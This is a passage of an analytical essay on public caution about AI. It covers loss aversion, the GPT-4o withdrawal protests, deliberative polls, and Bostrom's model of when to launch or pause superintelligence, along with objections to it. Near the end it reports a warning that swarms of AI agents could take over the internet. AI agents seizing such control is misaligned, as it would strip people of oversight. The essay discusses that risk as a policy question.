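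The gap between $6 and $98 is far too large to measure λ. The parents were bidding for an upgrade to a tool their children could use for free, whereas the users were considering a month with no AI tools. People may also name larger sums when the money is imaginary. A fair comparison would repeat the mug experiment with non-users and a month's access to AI. If sellers and choosers named similar amounts, people would value AI without being especially averse to losing it.

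### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT for over a year, with GPT-5. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that there was no transition period, so users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received the new one. Many protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and that it had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

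OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Activity peaked around this second withdrawal. About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and some gave two. Of these posts, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.

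The protesters wanted to keep an AI system that had not existed two years earlier, so their reference point had clearly moved. But many of them rejected a newer system that its maker considered better. Someone who gets used to one model can resist its successor for the same reasons that other people resisted AI in the first place.

It is harder to say whether the protesters were biased. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested complaints that the newer models were colder and, as its title indicates, did not find them less empathetic than GPT-4o. If so, some users may have judged the new models harshly because they were unfamiliar. But the new models could still differ in other ways that matter to someone who had built a working routine around GPT-4o. Bostrom and Ord's point about mugs also applies, since becoming fond of something through long use is not an error.

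Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. In about 27% of them, users expressed a personal attachment to the model, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts with complaints about losing the freedom to choose were also more likely to mention users' rights. A person could object to losing that choice without feeling especially attached to GPT-4o.

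The protesters were also few. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while the service had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day shortly before the second withdrawal. That figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it themselves. But most people used whichever model OpenAI made the default. Gal and Rucker would call this inertia, and here it helped a new technology spread, because users who did nothing got the newer model.

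### Why people use AI more and still worry about it

People can value AI in their own lives and still think it is bad for society. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of adults said chatbots made them more productive and 5% said less productive. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, compared with 31% who expected a negative effect on themselves. People who save time by using a chatbot learn little from that about whether AI will put others out of work.

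Competition can even make people use AI more while they wish nobody did. When parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment imagined that 80% rather than 20% of other teenagers used AI, they offered over 60% more for the subscription. But 44% said they would prefer a world where no students were allowed to use AI. Among parents who had read about a study in which pupils with access to AI later did worse on tests without it, 57% preferred that, although they offered just as much for the subscription.

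These parents need not be loss averse or inconsistent. Suppose every family's welfare is 0 if no student uses AI and −5 if all students do, because students learn less. A family that gives up AI alone falls to −15, because its child also falls behind. It would want to be paid at least 10 to give up AI alone, yet it would gain 5 from a ban that applied to everyone. So as AI spreads, going without it becomes a loss, as the bias view predicts, but people's objections to AI remain. A high price for giving up AI is therefore weak evidence that people approve of it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found the same pattern with TikTok and Instagram, which some active users would prefer not to exist.

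Experience may also teach people about AI's faults, and algorithm aversion could magnify the effect. Young adults, who use chatbots the most, are as likely to say that these tools hurt their creativity as that they help it. But poor performance is unlikely to be the main reason for the recent rise in concern. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI was worse than people at driving fell by seven percentage points, and the shares who said so about financial and medical advice fell by less. People seem to be rating AI's abilities more highly while worrying more about its effects, which makes sense if they expect more capable AI to take more jobs.

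The trends cannot show how much of this comes from using AI and how much from news about it, because both increased at the same time. In Switzerland, the share of news coverage that mentioned AI tripled around the time of the two surveys. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026. The timing is some evidence that news mattered more. Concern among people over 30 jumped in 2023, when far fewer of them had used a chatbot, and did not keep rising as use spread. The Mechanical Turk experiment also supports this, since eight short comments changed workers' opinions about AI in government, while working for an algorithm did not.

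## Whether policy should follow preferences that may be biased

Suppose that part of the public's caution about AI comes from loss aversion, and that fewer people would want to slow AI down if they weighed gains and losses equally. A government could follow people's actual preferences or try to work out what they would want without the bias. The choice affects the policy's legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision even if they disagree with it.

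### Correcting for error

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that regulators should not simply adopt the public's caution. He objects to the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation even without proof of likely harm, on the grounds that inaction creates risks too. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic AI risks new kinds of mistake, but one that refuses it risks missing tumours the AI would have found. The principle forbids both choices, so people can follow it only by ignoring some of the risks.

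Sunstein argues that loss aversion often determines which risks people ignore. People notice what they might lose by changing the status quo and neglect the benefits they would miss by keeping it. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, focus on how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Sunstein suggests that experts sometimes disagree with the public because experts look at benefits as well as harms, while the public looks only at harms. His 2005 book *Laws of Fear* adds that politicians and interest groups exploit these habits.

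This describes how some people view AI, such as the Britons who thought it could have no positive impact. But most Americans in the Wisconsin survey saw both risks and benefits for society, so they were not looking only at harms. The errors also do not all favour caution. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) notes that some habits of mind push people towards action and others towards inaction. Someone who has never seen an AI disaster may find one hard to imagine and worry too little. A government that tried to correct the public's errors would sometimes have to be more cautious than the public.

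Sunstein's later work on AI leaves more room for precaution than his earlier work might suggest. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) considers cases where people can name the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. Some people think AI creates such a risk of catastrophe. One response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks sensible.

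The rule is most plausible under three conditions that Sunstein takes from John Rawls: nobody can estimate the probabilities, people could hardly accept the worst outcome, and they care little about the extra gains they would give up. Advanced AI may well meet the first two. The third is harder because the gains could include cures for diseases, and Sunstein warns against eliminating a worst case if doing so would also eliminate "miracles".

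Sometimes the right choice is clear even without probabilities. Sunstein says a ban would be a bad idea if a use of AI would cost $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. The case for correcting the public's preference would be much stronger if people accepted those figures and still wanted a ban than if they feared an unknown chance of catastrophe.

Some errors can be corrected without overriding people's choices. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) proposes AI "choice engines" that would help consumers overcome biases and gaps in their knowledge while leaving them largely free to choose. Such a tool could help someone choose a mortgage, but it would not settle how fast companies should develop AI, because workers can't opt out of the resulting labour market.

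### Losses that people really feel

Correcting for loss aversion makes sense only if people are mistaken to give losses extra weight, but they could be accurately predicting how much the losses will hurt.

The household in the earlier example would save 150 a month from AI and lose 100 in wages. It opposes the change because it expects the loss to hurt as much as a gain of 200 would please it. Suppose researchers ask similar households, in a region where AI arrived two years earlier, how large a saving would make up for the lost wages. If the answer is 120, the first household has overestimated its loss by 80. The government has good reason to leave that 80 out of its calculation, and the change is worth 150 − 120 = 30. If the answer is still 200, the household's forecast was right, and the change would leave it worse off by 50. A government that disregarded this because it thinks the lost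 wages shouldn't hurt so much would be ignoring a real harm.

A loss that fades still harms people while it lasts. That harm is a reason to give them notice, retraining or temporary pay, but because it is temporary, it is a weak reason to block the change permanently.

This argument has limits. A worker is entitled to say how much losing her own job would hurt her. But giving deaths caused by automated cars twice the weight of deaths caused by human drivers is much harder to defend, because the people who die lose just as much either way. Much of the public's pessimism is also about AI's effect on society, so the losses felt by people who fear for their own jobs support only part of the public's caution.

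People who grow up with AI will also not feel the loss of an earlier way of life. In the example, a household that never knew the old wage would be 50 better off. If generations are the same size and the figures don't change, the next generation's gain cancels the present generation's loss, and each later generation adds a further gain. A government that counted only the losses people feel today would ignore the gains to those later households.

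### Who decides that a preference is a mistake

Democracies do not test voters for bias, so a vote cast out of fear counts as much as one cast after a month of reading. If officials could discard the votes they thought irrational, the losing side would have little reason to accept the result. On this view, a majority has the authority to decide even if its members weigh losses twice as heavily as gains.

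A majority has the authority to set policy through elections and legislatures, not through opinion polls, and that authority does not make it right. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not chosen a law or accepted its drawbacks. A government can therefore disagree with the polls, explain why, and let voters judge its decision at the next election. It has a weaker case for keeping the decision away from voters on the grounds that they are biased.

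The people who would correct the public's preferences also have interests. Sunstein says that European farmers invoke precaution to keep out American competitors who use genetically modified crops. A hostile magazine review, America's *Laws of Fear* (2005), accused him of taking industry's side and treating the public as irrational victims of panic, when industrial toxins were killing more than 60,000 Americans a year. His argument could be sound whichever side it helps, but a fear that experts call exaggerated may have a real cause, as the death toll suggests.

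Colorado's law on algorithms that make important decisions about people, in areas such as housing and healthcare, shows how such interests work in practice. Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* reports that industry tried to delay and ultimately weaken the law, while consumer advocates backed a rival bill. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) recounts that the state has since narrowed the law, after a federal lawsuit and an executive order critical of state laws like it. The original law may have been too strict, but the companies that would have had to comply with it were not neutral judges of that. Companies can also be loss averse, since one that has promised investors revenue from a new model will count a delay as a loss.

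EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. In the survey, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and only 10% for technology companies.

### Opinion after information and discussion

A government might ask people what they think after they have learned about a subject and discussed it, rather than choose between raw polls and experts who have a stake in the outcome. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. A control group answers the surveys without taking part in the discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes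 an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law, with 340 others as controls. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer, and its members write recommendations.

If people are cautious because they overlook AI's benefits, deliberation should make them less cautious. Deliberation has made people like AI more, but they still want control over it.

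The Swiss survey was the first stage of a citizens' assembly. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers used a weighted draw to choose 40 who reflected the region's ages, education and politics. They met for four days in November 2025. Members heard how AI works, what resources it needs and how it is changing society, and questioned two national politicians about data security and regulation. They then drafted and voted on 20 proposals.

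In the exit survey, which 39 of the 40 members completed, they reported a more favourable view of AI on average, and the shift was statistically significant. Yet they proposed a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also wanted more funding for AI research. They summed up their position as "AI, good servant, bad master", and did not want AI to make decisions in their place.

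Forty people are too few to represent a region, and those who give up two weekends to discuss AI probably differ from those who don't. The organisers report no control group, and the main expert, Marcel Salathé, co-directs the centre that ran the assembly. He may have made members more favourable to AI, which would make their support for strong rules more striking.

An Irish citizens' jury reached a similar position on AI in healthcare. Its 24 members, who met between September and December 2024, called AI a "defining opportunity" for Ireland in their report, while asking for strong legislation and for AI always to work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

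Larger deliberative polls with control groups support the first half of this pattern. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one run with Meta in October 2024. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, and about 1,000 others served as controls. Participants in several countries came to see much greater benefits in AI, and in Turkey the share who used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Fewer participants agreed afterwards that more proactive agents are intrusive, but they still preferred to choose whether an agent remembered their behaviour rather than have it do so by default.

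In November 2025, the same laboratory, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, ran a forum with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, for 503 people in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it. People who opposed these uses simply because they were new would have less reason to change their minds when such safeguards were added.

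Both forums had sponsors with products to sell, although outside organisations checked the 2025 briefing materials for balance. The forums also focused on how agents should behave, so their results provide little evidence about how fast companies should develop more capable AI. A change in participants' average opinion can come from conformity as well as from new arguments.

Information does not change everyone's mind, even on narrower questions. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm as decision-maker. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not. Those who did not shift may have been stubborn, or may have cared about something other than the facts they received.

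### Caution after hearing what it costs

A survey by the University of Maryland comes closer to testing Sunstein's claim that people neglect the costs of precaution. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,202 adults about a rule that new AI programs must pass tests before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. The briefing said that AI could help create life-saving drugs and detect tumours earlier. Respondents then rated five arguments for the rule and five against, including these:

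| Argument | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For: government should prevent mass harm, not just react to it | 39% | 83% |
| For: a faulty program wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud | 47% | 84% |
| Against: caution will hurt innovation and lose many benefits | 20% | 60% |
| Against: officials could build their own bias into the tests | 25% | 69% |

After reading all ten arguments, 79% favoured the testing rule and 20% opposed it. At least 39% of respondents must therefore have found the argument about lost benefits convincing and still supported the rule. These people had not overlooked the lost benefits, although the survey gave no estimate of how large they would be.

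The survey presented the two sides slightly unequally. Each argument for the rule came before its reply, and the case for testing mentioned people who had lost their homes after a false accusation, while the case against mentioned no patient who had died waiting for an AI. If vivid examples sway people as much as Sunstein thinks, this difference in examples helped the supporters. Respondents also gave a verdict only at the end, so the survey can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

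### A standard for judging a preference

None of this gives a government a way to subtract λ from public opinion. It can instead give a preference more weight the better it does on these questions:

- Does it survive a change of wording that leaves the facts the same?
- Does it survive accurate information and discussion?
- Does it survive a fair statement of what both options would cost, including the cost of waiting?
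- Did the people who would bear the losses have a say?

Support for testing AI before release does fairly well on these questions. It was 79% after a long briefing in 2025, and the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found 78% support among 2,509 adults in February 2026, using a differently worded question. This support has been only partly checked against the third question, because respondents heard that testing has costs but not how many people a delay might harm.

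If support for a policy disappears when people learn what it would cost, a government has good reason not to rely on the earlier polls. If support holds and officials still think the public is wrong, they have to persuade it. The same applies to public enthusiasm for rapid deployment. People who stand to lose from either deployment or delay should have a say, including call-centre workers before a company replaces them and patients before a regulator delays a treatment they are waiting for.

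## Whether public caution can justify a pause

When pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast, they usually don't mention the downsides of a slowdown. A few recent surveys mention at least one downside, and most of their respondents still choose caution.

### What people choose when they hear a cost

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters to weigh stricter rules for AI against the country's lead over China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. The company had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when the risk it mentioned was that American companies might become less competitive. Voters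 did care about that risk, since a majority in the same survey wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress.

Many of them may have thought they would give up little by slowing AI down, because they expected it to make their lives worse. In another Change Research survey, of 1,741 voters in February 2026, 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of that 70%, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% expected it to be positive.

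In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

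Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, participants chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time, by a rough calculation. The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. It was also stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, so beliefs about danger seem to explain part of it.

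This experiment comes closer than the Change Research polls to telling people which benefits they might give up. Before choosing, participants read about AI's risks and its possible benefits, such as higher productivity at work and better security in policing. But "innovation" is still an abstract loss. Neither the experiment nor the polls asked people to consider a patient who dies because a treatment arrives a year late.

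### The argument that the present is not safe

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays because of the people who would die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas some writers compare it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. A pause would preserve the present situation, in which everyone now alive is going to die. Supporting a pause because the present seems safe is therefore a mistake, and it looks like status quo bias.

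Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and counts only the years that people alive today can expect to live. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be about 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Then:

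- without superintelligence, a person expects 40 years;
- with superintelligence, a person expects (1 − x) × 1,400 years.

Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97%. If people would live only 60 more years after a successful launch, x must be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Loss aversion hardly changes the first result. Suppose a person treats the 40 years they expect to live as the baseline, so that success is a gain of 1,360 years and failure a loss of 40. With λ = 2, the loss counts as 80, and the person should still accept any risk below 1,360 / (1,360 + 80), or about 94%. They would need a λ above 306 to reject a 10% risk. Someone who rejects that risk with a lower λ must doubt that they would live 1,400 years, value the distant years much less than the near ones, or care about something the model leaves out. Loss aversion matters more if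 success brings only 20 extra years, because a λ of 2 then lowers the highest acceptable risk from 33% to 20%.

The limit depends heavily on how much people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the 40 years count as about 18 in Bostrom's formula and the 1,400 as about 33, and the limit falls from 97% to 44%. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 72%.

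### Why the model often favours a short pause late in development

Few supporters of a pause want to give up superintelligence forever, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but in his model about 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit.

Suppose the risk that the launch fails starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, but it also exposes each person to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Since the launch would have had only about an even chance of succeeding, this lowers each person's chance of a long life by about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly better. But each further year reduces the risk by less, and as the launch becomes safer, people who die before it miss a better chance of a long life. The gain and loss from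 waiting longer become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%.

Bostrom's formula can be rearranged to give the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105. The table combines this formula with Bostrom's waiting times:

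| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, launching at once is better if safety research is very slow, even with a 50% risk of killing everyone, because waiting would barely reduce the risk. If the research is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace.

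Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligent system is ready but not yet in wide use, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work instead of studying only weaker ones. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, by which time the risk has almost halved. After that, it falls too slowly to justify the deaths that would occur during a longer wait. This version of the model discounts the future, assumes that life would get better, and allows for some risk aversion.

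The same reasoning can favour going faster now. Suppose such a system is five years away and the risk is 20%. If developers could shorten the five years by any amount, the best policy in Bostrom's model would be to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model therefore supports a public that wants AI to slow down today only in its preference for a slower final stage.

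A fixed pause is also worse than one that depends on evidence. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the pause by about two years.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Development could move to military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast afterward. A temporary pause could also become permanent if the people in charge were always healthy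 enough to prefer waiting.

These dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom thinks a pause by a leading developer that has time to spare is relatively attractive, since it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer but would also be more likely to continue after it stopped being useful.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The model counts only people who are alive today, so it treats human extinction as no worse than the early deaths of everyone now living. If safety research reduces the risk of extinction by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when that risk has fallen to 32%. Waiting another 30 years would reduce it to about 7%, but about half of today's population would die in the meantime. That wait is too long for someone who cares only about people alive today, but a much better chance that later generations will exist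 could easily justify it for someone who also cares about them.

Bostrom accepts this limit. He cites his earlier work showing that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delays make extinction less likely. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he doesn't claim only the interests of existing people matter. He thinks those interests may be one part of a more plausible view, and he wants to work out what that part implies. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a legislature couldn't adopt his waiting times without first deciding how much future people matter.

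Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the share of humanity that dies, instead of the probability that everyone does. If 100 people have 40 years left each, they have 4,000 years in total. If 97 of them die now and the other three live for 1,400 years each, the total is 4,200. Most people would find this trade monstrous, but under the model it is as acceptable as a 97% risk that everyone dies. The trade would even be better for future generations than that risk, because some people would survive to have children.

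Bostrom replies that the simple model was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also thinks that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a risky technology go ahead. Both replies are fair, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy cannot settle the matter. His more elaborate models have the same problem. In one that includes discounting and some aversion to risk, launching at once is still optimal at a 50% risk if safety research can make no progress.

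The argument also assumes that superintelligence would greatly extend life. Superintelligence might cure many diseases without stopping ageing, or its treatments might reach only some people. Medicine might also improve greatly without superintelligence, so fewer people would die during a pause. Bostrom considers a case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch. In the scenario that began with a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He does not estimate how likely such an improvement is.

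The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with a 20% or even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He considers it paternalistic to reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, and he does not accept such paternalism when it involves a large risk of killing everyone. He thinks the builders of superintelligence should first obtain consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

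Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion by saying that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the odds can help them make it. But if the patient decides, the surgery analogy supports Häggström, since a surgeon who operated without asking would be doing wrong even if the odds were good.

Humanity also differs from a single patient because everyone would undergo the operation at the same time. Bostrom points out that old and ill people have reason to want it sooner than young and healthy people, who risk less by waiting. This is consistent with the AP-NORC poll, in which adults under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than those aged 60 or older, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). However, few respondents were probably thinking about living for centuries.

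Häggström's rule makes waiting the default. Launching superintelligence would require a majority's agreement, but waiting would not require the consent of people who are dying. He could defend this difference by saying that a majority can end a pause at any time, while extinction is permanent. That is a good reason to treat launching and waiting differently, but ending the pause later would not help people who die during it.

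### Support for slowing down and support for a halt

The public's wish to slow AI down meets some of the criteria for judging a preference well and others poorly. It is consistent across question wordings, since majorities choose caution whether pollsters ask about speed, regulation or competition with China. There is less evidence about whether people still hold this view after discussing it, because the deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies were mostly about how to govern AI, not how fast to build it.

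The evidence is weakest on how the public views the downsides of caution. Survey questions have mentioned that caution might reduce innovation or help China, but not that it might lead to deaths. Researchers could run a conjoint experiment on a one-year pause, varying both the reduction in the risk of catastrophe and the number of patients who would die waiting for treatments. Support should rise with the risk reduction and fall with the number of deaths if people are weighing the two, but change little if they only want the world to stay as it is.

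Not everyone who would be harmed by pausing or by going ahead has had a say, and American voters cannot consent on everyone's behalf. A pause by American companies would delay treatments for patients abroad, and going ahead would expose the whole world to the risks of transformative AI.

Even firm support for slowing AI would not be support for halting it. CBS News found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom criticises, want much more than a slowdown. They want a global ban on advanced AI, with no fixed end date, that would also cover research into better algorithms. Suppose 64% of people want AI to slow down, but they split evenly between favouring safety tests, a temporary halt and a permanent treaty. Each policy would then be the first choice of only about 21% of the public.

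A treaty would also need the United States and China to join. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese participants preferred national regulation of AI to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. But the proposals concerned AI in work, policing and war, so someone could prefer national regulation of those uses and still favour a treaty on superintelligence.

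Public caution therefore gives a legislature good reason to consider a slowdown, and to ask anyone who wants to go faster to explain why the risks are worth taking. It does not determine how long a pause should last or what it should cover. As in the tax office example, the case for waiting is strongest if researchers will use the time to learn something. A law could state what they must find out before development resumes, and could expire unless legislators renewed it. That would reduce the risk of the pause becoming permanent.

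### When the companies asked for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed that the pace should slow. Amodei also wanted independent auditors to check companies' safety standards, and countries to cooperate on rules. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel) reports that a few days earlier, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

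These calls make it harder to dismiss public caution as ignorance of what AI can do. The executives know the technology well, expect great benefits from it and make money by selling it. They may still have had selfish reasons, since a joint slowdown could save their companies money and make it harder for new competitors to catch up. But the public had not simply adopted the companies' view, since the Economist/YouGov poll found a large majority worried about the pace of AI in May, four months before Amodei's essay. The essay may have influenced some answers in the AP-NORC and CBS News polls, which came after it.

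Executives who call for a slowdown could sincerely want one and still not begin it alone, because their company could lose out to rivals that keep racing. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both race and 12 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns 5 and its rival earns 15. Both earn more if they slow down together than if both race, but each earns more by racing whatever the other does. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing limits or safety checks. Governments face the same problem. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

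Amodei's proposal would slow development now, whereas Bostrom's model favours speeding towards a late pause. The difference may be smaller than it looks. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei warned swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within as little as six months. If systems that dangerous are so close, slowing down now may already be a pause late in development. Researchers would also have more capable systems to study than they had a few years ago, and Bostrom's main reason for pausing late is to let them study such systems.

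Agreement among the companies does not give a slowdown democratic authority, however. Häggström had worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead without asking the public. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, but if it is voluntary, a few executives would still make the decision and could reverse it when it became expensive. A legislature could make the slowdown binding on every company in its country, and would answer to voters for the consequences.

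## What public caution means for mandates and rapid deployment

A mandate is a rule that requires people or organisations to use or accept AI, or to keep a human alternative to it. A mandate to use AI can take away something people already have, and so can rapid deployment, as when a call-centre worker loses her job to a system she never agreed to. A pause withholds gains that people do not yet have, such as a new treatment.

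If losses weigh twice as much as equal gains (λ = 2), loss aversion makes a mandate that costs a household 100 a month feel twice as bad as a pause that denies it a saving of 100 a month. Omission bias adds to the difference, because people see ordering hospitals to use AI as an action, but not leaving patients to wait for a treatment. People also resent having no choice, even when a change leaves them no worse off.

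Some of this difference is justified. People build plans on what they have, so a worker who loses 100 a month may fall behind on her mortgage, while one who does not get a rise of 100 has seldom borrowed against it. But when lives are at stake, the difference is as hard to defend as giving extra weight to deaths caused by automated cars. Consent does not always favour a pause either. A pause overrides the wishes of a dying patient who wants to take an AI-designed drug, just as a mandate overrides those of a patient who wants a human doctor. Letting each patient choose would respect both, but a worker has no such choice when her employer automates.

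### AI that people cannot avoid

Few people can choose their police force, and a patient in an ambulance seldom chooses the hospital. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested how the use of AI affects trust in such institutions. They collected 18,758 responses between July 2020 and April 2021. One random group rated, for example, how far they trusted the people in charge of hospitals to do what is best for society, and another group rated hospitals that use AI. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

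| Institution | No mention of AI | Uses AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.8 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.4 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.4 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.2 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Collins and Jones suggest that government agencies gained because Americans trust the government even less than they trust AI. The ratings move closer together when AI is involved, as they would if people averaged their trust in the institution with their trust in AI. But averaging cannot explain why the police lost twice as much trust as hospitals, which started from nearly the same level. People probably also care about what the AI is used for, since a mistake by the police can put someone in jail.

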